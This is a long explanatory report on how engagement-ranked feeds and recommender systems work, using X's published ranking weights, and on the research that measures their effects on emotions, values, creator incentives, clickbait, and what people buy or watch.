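# How Social Media Feeds and Recommender Systems Affect Decisions and Collective Outcomes

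## How a ranked feed works and what counts as a collective outcome

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. On social media, its output is the feed, the ordered stream of items that a person scrolls through. The simplest feed is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large platforms now default to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how much it predicts the user will react to them. Engagement means recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Online shops, streaming services and navigation apps use similar software.

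Researchers in several disciplines have studied how these systems affect people, often using different words for the same thing. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and found inconsistent terminology and many conflicting findings. They noted that "polarisation" alone has at least twelve definitions in the literature.

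### From the inventory to the screen

X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of the code behind its default "For You" feed, which makes it the easiest system to describe. When the company first released code, in March 2023, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that the system was a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use (*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

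The process begins with the inventory, the set of posts that the platform could show a user. In the system that X (2026) documented in May, the inventory consists of recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers from the whole platform. A ranker can't examine every post each time somebody opens the app, so a step that takes less computation, called candidate selection, comes first. For followed accounts, the software fetches recent posts. For strangers, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network turns each post into a list of the same length, and a search finds the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an author the user has blocked or muted.

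Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, uses the user's recent engagement to estimate the probability of each possible reaction to each candidate post. The May documentation lists fifteen reactions. Most are welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or lingering on the post. Four are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The predictions for a post do not depend on which other posts are competing with it. X says it has removed all hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant. This leaves past reactions as the main evidence of what a user wants, though they can be a poor guide.

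The system combines the predictions for each post into a single score. It then adjusts the scores, sorts the posts and keeps the top ones, and a last check removes spam, gore and deleted posts. What the user does with the posts shown becomes part of the history for the next round.

### The scoring rule

The score is a weighted sum over all the reactions:

score = sum over reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

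Suppose only two reactions count, and a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. The model estimates that this user has a 10 percent chance of liking Post A, which is pleasant, and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it. For Post B, which is more provocative, it estimates a 4 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply.

- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235
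- Post B: 1 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58

Post B scores much higher, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like post A. With equal weights, post A would rank first, with a score of 0.105 against 0.06. The posts tie when a reply counts for exactly four likes, and post B ranks first at any higher ratio. So the weights, which people at the company set, can decide the order even when the predictions stay the same.

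In the code Twitter released in 2023, a reply has 27 times the weight of a like. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of that code, lists the weights as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August 2026 code whose author worked with AI help, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports and likes it has already received. A widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes confused the two. It compared the weight of a report, −234, with that of a like, which was 0.5 in August. Rare reactions also need large weights to affect the score noticeably, since their predicted probability may be only one in ten thousand. A heavy weight on replies therefore partly corrects for how seldom people reply, and an outsider cannot tell from the ratio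 of weights alone how much replies contribute to a typical score.

### What X has changed since 2023

The 2023 system apparently did not use dwell time, which is how long a user pauses on a post. Narayanan considered this a strength, because people stare at many things they would never choose to share. The 2026 system does use dwell time, and in the August code each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

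According to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the August release had 10 to 15 times as much code as the May one and added the weights and a ranker that outsiders can run. The number of separate predictions had risen to about sixty. An ordinary reply now had a weight of 5, which was 10 times the weight of a like, down from 27 times.

X has increased the weight it gives to replies between friends. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August that it was "no longer true" that the system favours replies in general, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported. He said that angry replies had been bringing people more of what angered them, so in July X gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, which cut such content by an order of magnitude. He gave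 no data for that drop in the remarks 404 Media quoted. In the code, the boost applies only to original posts between people who follow each other, and it adds 15 to the base reply weight of 5, a fourfold increase. The change helps friends' posts overtake strangers' provocations, but an ordinary reply still outweighs a like ten to one.

The weights have kept changing. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, described the early December 2026 version in a thread titled *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The table compares his figures with those for August.

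| Predicted reaction | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Ordinary reply | 5 | not listed |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

If the ordinary reply weight is still 5, a reply now counts as much as about seven likes, and post B would still beat post A. In December, X also made a change aimed at posts that fish for replies. It labels such posts and says that predicted replies do not count in their ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code.

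The software also adjusts the weighted sum. In the August code, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps only 75 percent of its score. An author's second post in the batch keeps 62.5 percent and the third 43.75 percent, down to a floor of 25 percent. With the August weights, example post A scores 0.075 and B scores 0.12. If the user doesn't follow B's author, B drops to 0.09, still above A. If B is also that author's second post in the batch, it drops to about 0.056, below A. The software then spreads out similar posts, gives one little-seen post from a small account a chance at around fifteenth place, and moves posts so that advertisements sit next to suitable neighbours. It selects fifty posts but shows thirty-five, so that it can replace any that fail the final check.

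Published code is limited evidence of how a feed works. Narayanan objected in 2023 that nobody could run Twitter's code to find out why a given post reached a given person, because the models learn to rank from users' private data, which Twitter could not release. X now lets outsiders run a ranker, which weakens that objection somewhat. But outsiders still cannot check that X's servers use the published settings, and how a weight affects what people see depends on how millions of users respond.

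### Decisions and collective outcomes

A decision is one person's choice among options, such as which film to watch tonight. Many decisions are interdependent, meaning that their outcome or appeal depends on what other people choose. For example, even the best messaging app is of little use to someone whose friends all use another one.

A collective outcome is the combined result of many people's choices. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver picks a sensible route, and together those routes produce a jam that no one chose. Hit songs, bank runs and a crowd's estimate of a number are also collective outcomes. Pappalardo and colleagues separate effects on individuals from what they call systemic effects, and the two can go in opposite directions. Suppose four readers each buy one book, all different, and a recommender then persuades them all to buy the same two books instead. Each reader's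 purchases become more varied, but the number of titles sold falls from four to two.

A platform-wide effect is one that appears only when everyone's feed changes, because users and creators respond to each other. Suppose a video site starts to favour short clips. If it does this for one viewer, that viewer sees more short clips, but if it does it for everybody, cooks who used to post ten-minute recipes start posting thirty-second ones, and the long recipes become hard to find even for people who search for them.

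### Five ways to measure an effect

Researchers outside the platforms have five main ways to study feeds. The least intrusive is the audit, in which they record what a feed shows and compare it with a baseline. The comparison measures amplification, the extra exposure that ranking gives a post. If football makes up 10 percent of the posts from the accounts a person follows and 20 percent of the ranked feed, ranking has doubled its share. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 715 American users of X install a browser extension in September and October 2024. The extension collected their "For You" feed and, as the baseline, their "Following" feed. Because the baseline holds only posts from followed accounts, the measure cannot cover strangers' posts. An audit also shows what people saw but not how it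 affected them. The team logged participants' reactions for 24 hours, but this produced only 961 usable events from 149 people, and the researchers say their explanation of why the feed amplifies what it does still needs a causal test.

Researchers test for causal effects by changing something for some people and comparing them with a group they leave alone. For example, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 and measured their political attitudes and behaviour on the site. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later gap between them comes from the feed. The experiment can't show which part of the feed caused the gap, because switching feeds changes the scoring, the share of posts from strangers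 and the age of the posts all at once.

Reranking through a browser extension is more precise because researchers can change one factor at a time. The extension intercepts the feed on the participant's computer and reorders it before the page appears, for instance by moving hostile posts down. Researchers don't need the platform's permission, but they can only rearrange what the platform has already sent, and extensions don't reach the phone apps where many people do most of their scrolling.

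Experimenters also pay people to leave a platform. They offer money to a group of users, then ask a random part of that group to deactivate their accounts for some weeks while the rest carry on as usual. This measures the effect of the whole platform, including messages from friends and the time it takes up, so researchers can learn little from it about ranking. The results also cover only people willing to leave for the amount offered, and depend on what those people do with the time instead.

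These three experiments share a deeper weakness. Each treats scattered individuals, perhaps a few thousand among tens of millions, while the rest of the platform carries on as before. The statistics for such a trial rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption, that one person's result depends only on that person's own treatment. This is often false on a social network. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that researchers can never isolate the control group, because its members see and react to what treated users do.

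Invented numbers make the problem plain. Say that 20 of every 100 posts in people's feeds are hostile, and that a new ranking rule brings this down to 15 for a person who receives it alone, by choosing calmer posts from the same inventory. Give the rule to everyone, and writers who provoke for attention lose their audience. Some stop, the inventory itself grows calmer, and the figure falls to 5. The platform-wide effect is a drop of 15, and the experiment finds a drop of 5. In symbols, let Y(own, others) be the outcome given a person's own feed and everyone else's, with 1 for the new rule and 0 for the old:

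Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

An experiment on scattered individuals estimates the first bracket but not the second. The second could just as easily have the opposite sign, for example if calmer feeds led many people to post less. A null result from such a trial is therefore good evidence that changing one person's feed does little to that person over the period studied, but much weaker evidence about changing everyone's feed. Treating a large share of users doesn't fix this by itself, because the calmer inventory then also reaches the control group and narrows the gap between the groups.

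Randomising whole communities avoids this problem, and the fifth design does so on a small scale. Researchers build their own test platform, fill several separate copies of it with volunteers, and give every member of a copy the same ranking rule. Users can then respond to each other within a copy, and researchers can compare the copies. This design has much less statistical power than an individual trial. A thousand volunteers in groups of fifty provide only twenty independent observations of a collective outcome, whereas an individual trial would provide a thousand observations of a personal one. The volunteers are also mostly strangers to one another, with no reputation to protect on the site and no income that depends on their posts, and a study that lasts an hour or a few weeks gives them little time to learn what kinds of post rank highly.

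## What engagement ranking promotes, and how it changes what people post

A ranker that learns from clicks, likes and viewing time treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call this inference revealed preference. It is reasonable for a considered purchase, since someone who buys a train ticket to Leeds probably wants to go to Leeds, but it is weaker for choices that people make in a fraction of a second. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, so the host cannot tell whether to refill a bowl just from how much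 has been eaten.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues modeled this. A person reads a stream of posts one at a time, and an impulsive side and a reflective side share control. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The model treats the reflective side's judgement as what the person really wants.

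Three numbers describe the posts:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side while it is still interested. The authors measure it against the value of doing something else with the time, which they set at 1.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive side. The authors call this moreishness.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective side is still interested, the person reads 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − 1 from each. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the impulsive side keeps scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs 1 in lost time and brings nothing. So:

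posts read per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

worth of the visit to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Unwanted scrolling raises engagement but lowers the value of the visit to the person, and the platform measures only engagement. When the person reflects on whether to open the app, they take their weakness for scrolling into account and don't open it if the visit would leave them worse off overall.

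Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, so the person wants five posts per visit and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform picks increasingly moreish posts and changes nothing else.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive side (p) | Posts read per visit | Worth of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
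| 0.75 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An analyst who tracked only the number of posts read would count every step down to the fourth row as an improvement, and would then see the user quit without warning. The paper calls this going "cold turkey", and proves that in this setting the value of p that maximises reading always makes the visit worth exactly nothing to the user. Here that value is about 0.71, and the user reads 7.5 posts. If the platform instead found material that stays interesting for longer, with q at about 0.87 and p at 0, session length would be the same but the visit would be worth 3.75.

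Moreish posts can be good for the user, since gripping material is often good. Suppose a post's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, where a visit lasts 6.2 posts and has a net value of 4.0. As p rises further, the user reads more but gets less from the visit. When p reaches about 0.87, they read almost twelve posts for no net benefit.

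According to the same paper, when the most engaging selection of posts is not the best one for the user, there are two possibilities. Either it is more moreish than the best one, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per post, as a long series of instructional videos does when one short video would have been enough. If no post is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising what users get.

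The same arithmetic applies to design features. A break reminder acts like a post with no value and no moreishness, so it doesn't change the user's appetite for more. Replacing a tenth of the posts in the feed above with reminders raises the visit's worth from 0.17 to 0.24 when p is 0.7, but lowers it from 2.5 to 1.9 when p is 0.

A platform could survey people after their visits to find out what kind of content it has. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the posts are probably both valuable and hard to stop viewing. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, so one proposal is to use them to judge how far to trust engagement data.

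The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and fails only because it misreads them. A company that earns money from advertising has further reasons to favour long visits. But the model is theoretical, with no data behind it. It assumes that people accurately predict their own lapses and that their reflective side is the right judge. Someone who enjoys an hour of idle scrolling could dispute the second assumption.

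*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines whether users can correct the ranker themselves. It considers a listener who wants calm music while working, on a service that earns more the longer its autoplay runs. Other music keeps the listener's impulsive side listening for longer, so the service has no incentive to offer calm music if the listener uses it every time. To get calm music, the listener must go without the service often enough to make calm music the more profitable choice.

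### What Twitter's ranking promoted in 2023

Researchers can't observe p or v from outside a platform, but they can ask people about the posts in their feeds. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it copied the first ten posts of their ranked timeline. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the posts from both timelines, shuffled together. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both timelines.

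For each post, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. If they considered it political, they also said whether the author was hostile to people on the other side and whether the post had changed how they felt about each side. People could take part up to four times, and the researchers kept 1,730 completed surveys.

The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's ratings of the chronological timeline varied. Authors in the ranked timeline expressed more anger (0.47 SD), sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23) than those in the chronological timeline. Among political posts alone, the difference in authors' anger was 0.75. Posts in the ranked timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 each). Readers felt angrier (0.27), thought worse of their political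 opponents (−0.17) and thought slightly better of their own side (0.08).

The supplement to the study's preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), gives the raw averages behind these effect sizes. Participants rated post authors' emotions on a five-point scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Anger averaged 0.35 in the chronological timeline and 0.55 in the ranked one, while happiness averaged 1.3 in both. On average, then, posts in the ranked timeline still expressed more happiness than anger.

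When asked what they wanted to see, participants slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall (0.06 SD), but they preferred the chronological one for political posts (0.18 SD). On a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", political posts averaged 0.52 in the chronological timeline and 0.47 in the ranked one, so on average participants were fairly content with both. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the site. The two-sided user would spend more time on the ranked timeline while valuing it less, but this study found the lower valuation only for political posts.

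Milli and colleagues expected the ranked timeline to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankers partly on whether people come back. Readers did report more happiness (0.12), but they also reported more anger and more of the other two emotions measured.

The team then took the same posts, about twenty per person, and built a third timeline from the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the reader's opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. When the researchers instead broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without tilting the feed further towards the reader's side. Engagement ranking had already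 picked about half the pool, so people might also have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more to choose from.

These results cover only immediate reactions. Participants who felt worse about the other party after reading a post may not have felt that way for long, and testing whether feeds have a lasting effect on political opinions would require a different kind of experiment. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56 percent against 43). Their judgments of a post's tone could be biased, but the results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts instead.

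### Values people hold and values the feed promotes

Another way to check a feed is to compare it with what the user cares about in general, as Epstein and colleagues did in their 2024 audit of 715 American users of X. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed. For each participant, the researchers then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

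People's own values correlated positively with those in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with the values that the ranking amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), although the two groups' values matched those of the accounts they followed equally well. The ranked feed showed people more posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and fewer about caring, dependability and the environment. Participants had guessed that the amplified values were mildly in line with their own, with correlations of 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats.

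The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. Participants tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats' likes and 0.41 for their reposts, and 0.22 and 0.28 for Republicans'. But Republicans' replies went to posts that were close to neutral for them (0.06), and Democrats' replies went to posts that leaned slightly against their values (−0.07). The scoring rule also gives replies far more weight than likes. So when a Democrat replies angrily to an infuriating post, the ranker predicts more replies to similar posts and shows the person more of them, some of which draw further replies.

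This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Replies made up 6.8 percent of the reactions the team recorded, which would be about 65 of the 961 usable ones. In the same data, the posts that gathered the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a ranker that learns from everybody's reactions could produce the party gap even if Democrats never argued with strangers. Epstein and colleagues say that the loop needs a causal test. One such test would lower the weight on replies for randomly chosen users and check whether the mismatch shrinks.

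The team's preregistered replication again found a gap between the parties. The figure for Democrats was −0.20, close to the original, while the figure for Republicans changed from slightly negative to 0.04. The mismatch between X's ranking and Democrats' values therefore looks solid. For Republicans, both figures are close enough to zero that the ranking may have no overall tilt for or against their values.

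### The people who post learn too

Both audits examine which existing posts a ranker promotes. But the people who write posts also learn from reactions, because they can see which posts do well. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, argues that engagement ranking is a selection environment for messages, in which posters learn from the rewarded posts what spreads and so gradually change the supply of posts available to everyone.

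If he is right, experiments on scattered individuals can find little or no persuasion even while ranking does serious collective harm, because a change in what people post affects the whole platform. His article is a commentary, and its argument depends on other people's evidence that posters respond to rewards, that the rewards favour worse messages, and that ranking controls enough of a post's reach to be worth responding to.

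Studies disagree about whether people learn from likes. In 2021 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues reported that Twitter users whose outraged posts had drawn more likes and shares went on to express outrage more often. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* examined how soon 2,696 Twitter users posted again after each post and how many likes they had received. It compared seven explanations on 1,138 of the users and tested the best one on the other 1,558. That explanation combined sensitivity to likes with habit. Because the study looked at when people posted, it supports the idea that likes keep people posting but leaves open whether likes change what they write.

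*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) provides evidence against the idea that people learn what to post from likes. It covers 110 million messages from Parler, a network popular with American conservatives. When a user's hateful post received more upvotes than usual for that user's hateful posts, their next post was no more likely to be toxic (odds ratio 0.99, where 1 means no relation). For comments, the relation was slightly negative (0.98). Over periods of three and six months, a given person's toxicity did not rise and fall with the approval they received. People who received more approval were more toxic on average than people who received less, but this could mean that toxic users attract an appreciative audience. The data are observational, and a site full of hateful posts may be a poor place to study this kind of learning because regular users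 may have picked up the site's habits before the study period began.

What people see can also change what they share. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that removed personalised ranking for some users. It divided the percentage change in toxic posts shared by the percentage change in toxic posts seen, so a ratio of 1 would mean that sharing changed in proportion to exposure. Overall, sharing barely responded to exposure. It fell among users who had been seeing the most toxic content, while those who had been seeing the least saw more of it without personalisation but did not share more. Most people seem not to share whatever they see. But the experiment changed what people saw, not the rewards for posting, so it can't show how people would write if those rewards changed.

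Professional creators have more reason than ordinary users to study how a feed ranks posts, because their income depends on it. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some creators said that algorithms favour provocative material and that they had adjusted their work accordingly. Some also suspected that toxic comments under their posts helped them reach more people. Such beliefs affect what creators post even when they are wrong. If X stops rewarding angry replies, creators who still believe that anger increases their reach will probably keep writing angry posts for some time.

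### Clickbait and quality as a game

Whether competition for attention makes posts worse depends partly on creators' incentives, which economists and computer scientists study with game theory. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who each make one post and choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as a misleading headline. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and skip a post if it is not worth their time. From the posts a user would accept, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement score, and its creator earns a reward of 1. The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no creator could do better by changing only their own strategy.

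In Immorlica and colleagues' model, the better posts in equilibrium tend to contain more tricks to gain engagement. Tricks alone drive users away, so a creator has to add some quality with each additional trick. The paper also finds this positive relation between quality and tricks in Twitter data collected by Milli and colleagues.

They also find, more surprisingly, that making clickbait more expensive can lower the average quality of what people see. Suppose users put up with one unit of clickbait for each unit of quality, a unit of quality costs 1, and a creator will spend up to 1 to win the slot. If clickbait is free, the creator spends the whole budget on quality and produces one unit of each. If clickbait costs half as much as quality, one unit of each costs 1.5, so the same budget buys only two-thirds of a unit of each. Creators still use as much clickbait as users will bear, because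 it remains the cheaper way to raise engagement, but paying for it leaves less to spend on quality. The authors infer that publishing a ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, might raise the quality of posts.

Higher-quality posts don't necessarily make users better off, because clickbait increases along with quality. Suppose that adding clickbait takes no effort, all users tolerate it equally, and an effortless post with no tricks gives its reader a benefit of 0.2. Under engagement ranking, every creator adds tricks until the post is only just worth opening, so the reader gains nothing. If the platform instead picked at random from the acceptable posts, creators would have no reason to add effort or tricks, and readers would get the 0.2. Engagement ranking can therefore leave users worse off than random recommendations. In the model, it can also produce less engagement than ranking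 by quality would, because creators respond to whatever the platform rewards. A platform that cared only about engagement might therefore prefer to rank by quality if it could measure it, which it often can't.

Random selection would be a poor remedy because nobody would have a reason to make anything good. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about selecting by relevance alone. If a platform matches viewers to their favourite category and ignores quality, creators have no incentive to work at their videos, and quality collapses. Requiring videos to meet a minimum standard before they are shown restores the incentive. This works partly by showing lukewarm viewers some videos that are not worth their time. Their attention rewards creators for making better videos, and the keenest viewers benefit most.

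These models support part of Clementson's argument by showing that a ranking rule can change which posts people make, and that judging a rule on a fixed set of posts can give the wrong answer. They do not predict that posts will steadily get worse, because creators who compete for engagement also have to compete on quality. But the models assume that users can judge a post before they open it, whereas clickbait works mainly because people can't. Immorlica and colleagues also assume that the platform knows what each user will accept and that creators care only about being shown.

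### How much of a post's reach the ranking controls

Ranking can change what people post only if it strongly affects who sees each post, and this depends on how a platform connects its users. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 10,000 users on four kinds of network. In the Reddit version, people post to groups; in the Facebook version, they have friends, groups and pages; in the Twitter version, they follow one another; and in the TikTok version, every post can reach everybody. Each network ran once with a feed that showed the newest posts first and once with a feed that favoured the most reshared posts. Posts varied in quality from −1 to 1, and the table gives the average quality of what the simulated users saw.

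| Simulated network | Newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit (groups) | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook (friends, groups and pages) | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter (followers) | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok (everyone connected) | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Ranking by popularity slightly improved results on the Facebook and Twitter networks. Posts there have to pass from person to person, and the simulated users reshare only posts that meet their own standard of quality, so a popular post has already met the standards of many users. On the TikTok network, the posts that appeared in the first moments collected reshares and held the top places from then on, and the share of posts that anyone saw fell from 16.9 to 0.2 percent. The average quality of these top posts ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 over ten runs with identical settings, depending on which posts came first.

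Saeed and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the choice of algorithm, and that groups limit the algorithm's effect. Their null result for Reddit is less convincing than it looks, because the simulated Reddit had only 2,000 membership links for its 10,000 users, and fewer than 1 percent of posts reached any reader under either rule. Ranking has little effect when feeds are nearly empty, so a simulation of a busier Reddit might give a different result.

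The simulation also keeps the supply of posts fixed. Its users never learn what does well, so it tests how ranking changes what people see but not what they post. It still gives an idea of how much pressure ranking could put on writers. On the group-based network, a post reaches the same readers under both rules, so writers would have no reason to adapt. On the fully connected network, ranking decides almost everything, but it rewards early posting more than anything in the post itself. Writers would learn to post early, but would learn little about whether outrage helps a post spread. Real rankers predict each user's reactions instead of simply counting reshares, and TikTok's reportedly estimates how long a person will watch. That gives writers a more consistent signal to learn from than the simulated ranking did, and stronger reasons to make whatever holds people's attention.

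## How ranking steers what people buy, watch and spend time on

Travel sites, shops and streaming services rank things that people pay for, so economists can estimate the monetary value of a place on the list and the cost of a bad ranking. A ranking can steer a choice by affecting which options a person notices or how those options compare. Over months, it may also change what the person likes. Researchers have much better evidence about how rankings affect what people notice than about how they affect what people like.

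### What people notice

A simple model of choosing from a list subtracts the effort of reaching an item from what the item is worth to the person:

appeal = value − (effort per place × number of places below the top)

Because tastes differ, not everyone picks the option with the highest appeal. In the logit formula, a standard tool in economics, each option's share of buyers is proportional to e raised to the power of its appeal. Suppose two hotels have values of 1.2 and 1.0, and each place down the list lowers a hotel's appeal by 0.1 because it takes more effort to reach.

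| Arrangement | Appeal of the better hotel | Appeal of the worse hotel | Share choosing the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easy to reach | 1.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Better hotel first, worse hotel sixth | 1.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Worse hotel first, better hotel sixth | 0.7 | 1.0 | 57% |

Users choose the worse hotel whenever the better one is ranked more than two places below it, because the extra effort then outweighs the 0.2 difference in value.

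Sales figures alone can't show how strong this effect is, because platforms put popular items at the top. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024), a review of the economic research, cites an estimate that recommendations account for 75 percent of what people watch on Netflix. It adds that this may overstate the effect, since viewers would have found some of those programmes anyway. Measuring the effect cleanly requires the same item to appear in different positions at random.

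In 2012 and 2013, the travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order for about 30 percent of the searches in a dataset it later released. Using this data, Ursu (2018) found in *The Power of Rankings* that a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not which of the clicked hotels they booked. If a high position had made a hotel seem better, it should have affected that choice too. Ursu concluded that ranking mainly saves people the effort of searching, and estimated the average value of one position at $1.92.

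*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) studied 51,510 hotel searches with randomly ordered results, averaging 26 hotels per list. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of being clicked by 1.82 percentage points, about 40 percent of the average chance, and its chance of being booked by about 38 percent of the average. The data exclude people who clicked on nothing.

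Greminger's explanation is that most people never see the lower hotels. In his model, a visitor who has seen part of the list can scroll to the next hotel, open the page of one already seen, book, or leave. Each time, the visitor picks the option with the highest expected benefit after its cost. Scrolling to one more hotel costs an estimated 2 cents, but the expected benefit is usually small too. If the next hotel has a one in a thousand chance of beating the best one so far, by $15 on average, seeing it is worth only 1.5 cents, so the visitor stops scrolling.

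This is far less than $1.92, though both estimates come from the same Expedia data. Ursu's model assumes that visitors see the whole list at once and find lower hotels more costly to investigate, so the cost per position has to be large to explain why so few people click on them. In Greminger's model, a tiny cost is enough because people don't know about the hotels they haven't reached yet. He reports that his model reproduces the effect of position on bookings better than Ursu's.

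It also explains why good hotels gain more from a high place than bad ones do. If a move up the list doubles the number of people who see a hotel from 50 to 100, a hotel that 10 percent of viewers book gains five bookings, while one that 2 percent book gains one. In the Expedia data, cheaper hotels and generally more appealing ones did gain more. The effect of position on bookings was about 80 percent smaller for a hotel at the 90th percentile of price than for one at the 10th.

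### How options compare

Position can also change how much a price matters to people. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) ran a six-month experiment on a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service. They randomly varied the price and screen position of each recommended film across more than 600,000 households. A higher price put viewers off less when the film was towards the left of the screen, the side where people in that country start reading.

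A company can profit from this. Economists measure sensitivity to price by elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. A company earns most by charging 1.5 times what a film costs it when elasticity is 3, and 1.67 times when it is 2.5. If prominence lowered elasticity from 3 to 2.5, a film that costs the company $2 per rental would sell for $3.33 in the best slot and $3.00 elsewhere. In the experiment, though, the effect of the left-hand slots shrank over time, as viewers seem to have learned to tell good films from bad ones in those slots.

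The choice of which products appear together can matter even when the order is right. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) is a theoretical study of AI assistants that draw up shortlists for shoppers. It assumes that shoppers give quality too little weight when prices stand out. Suppose they count only 80 percent of any difference in quality, and compare these three products:

| Product | Quality, in dollars | Price | True benefit |
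|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Middle | 80 | 43 | 37 |
| Basic | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The premium product offers 40 more in quality than the basic one. The shopper counts this as 32, which is more than the extra price of 30, and so buys the premium product. Then an assistant finds a middle product and recommends it as the alternative, correctly ranking the premium one first. The premium product offers 20 more in quality than the middle one, which the shopper counts as 16. The extra price is 17, so the shopper buys the middle product and ends up 3 worse off than with the premium one.

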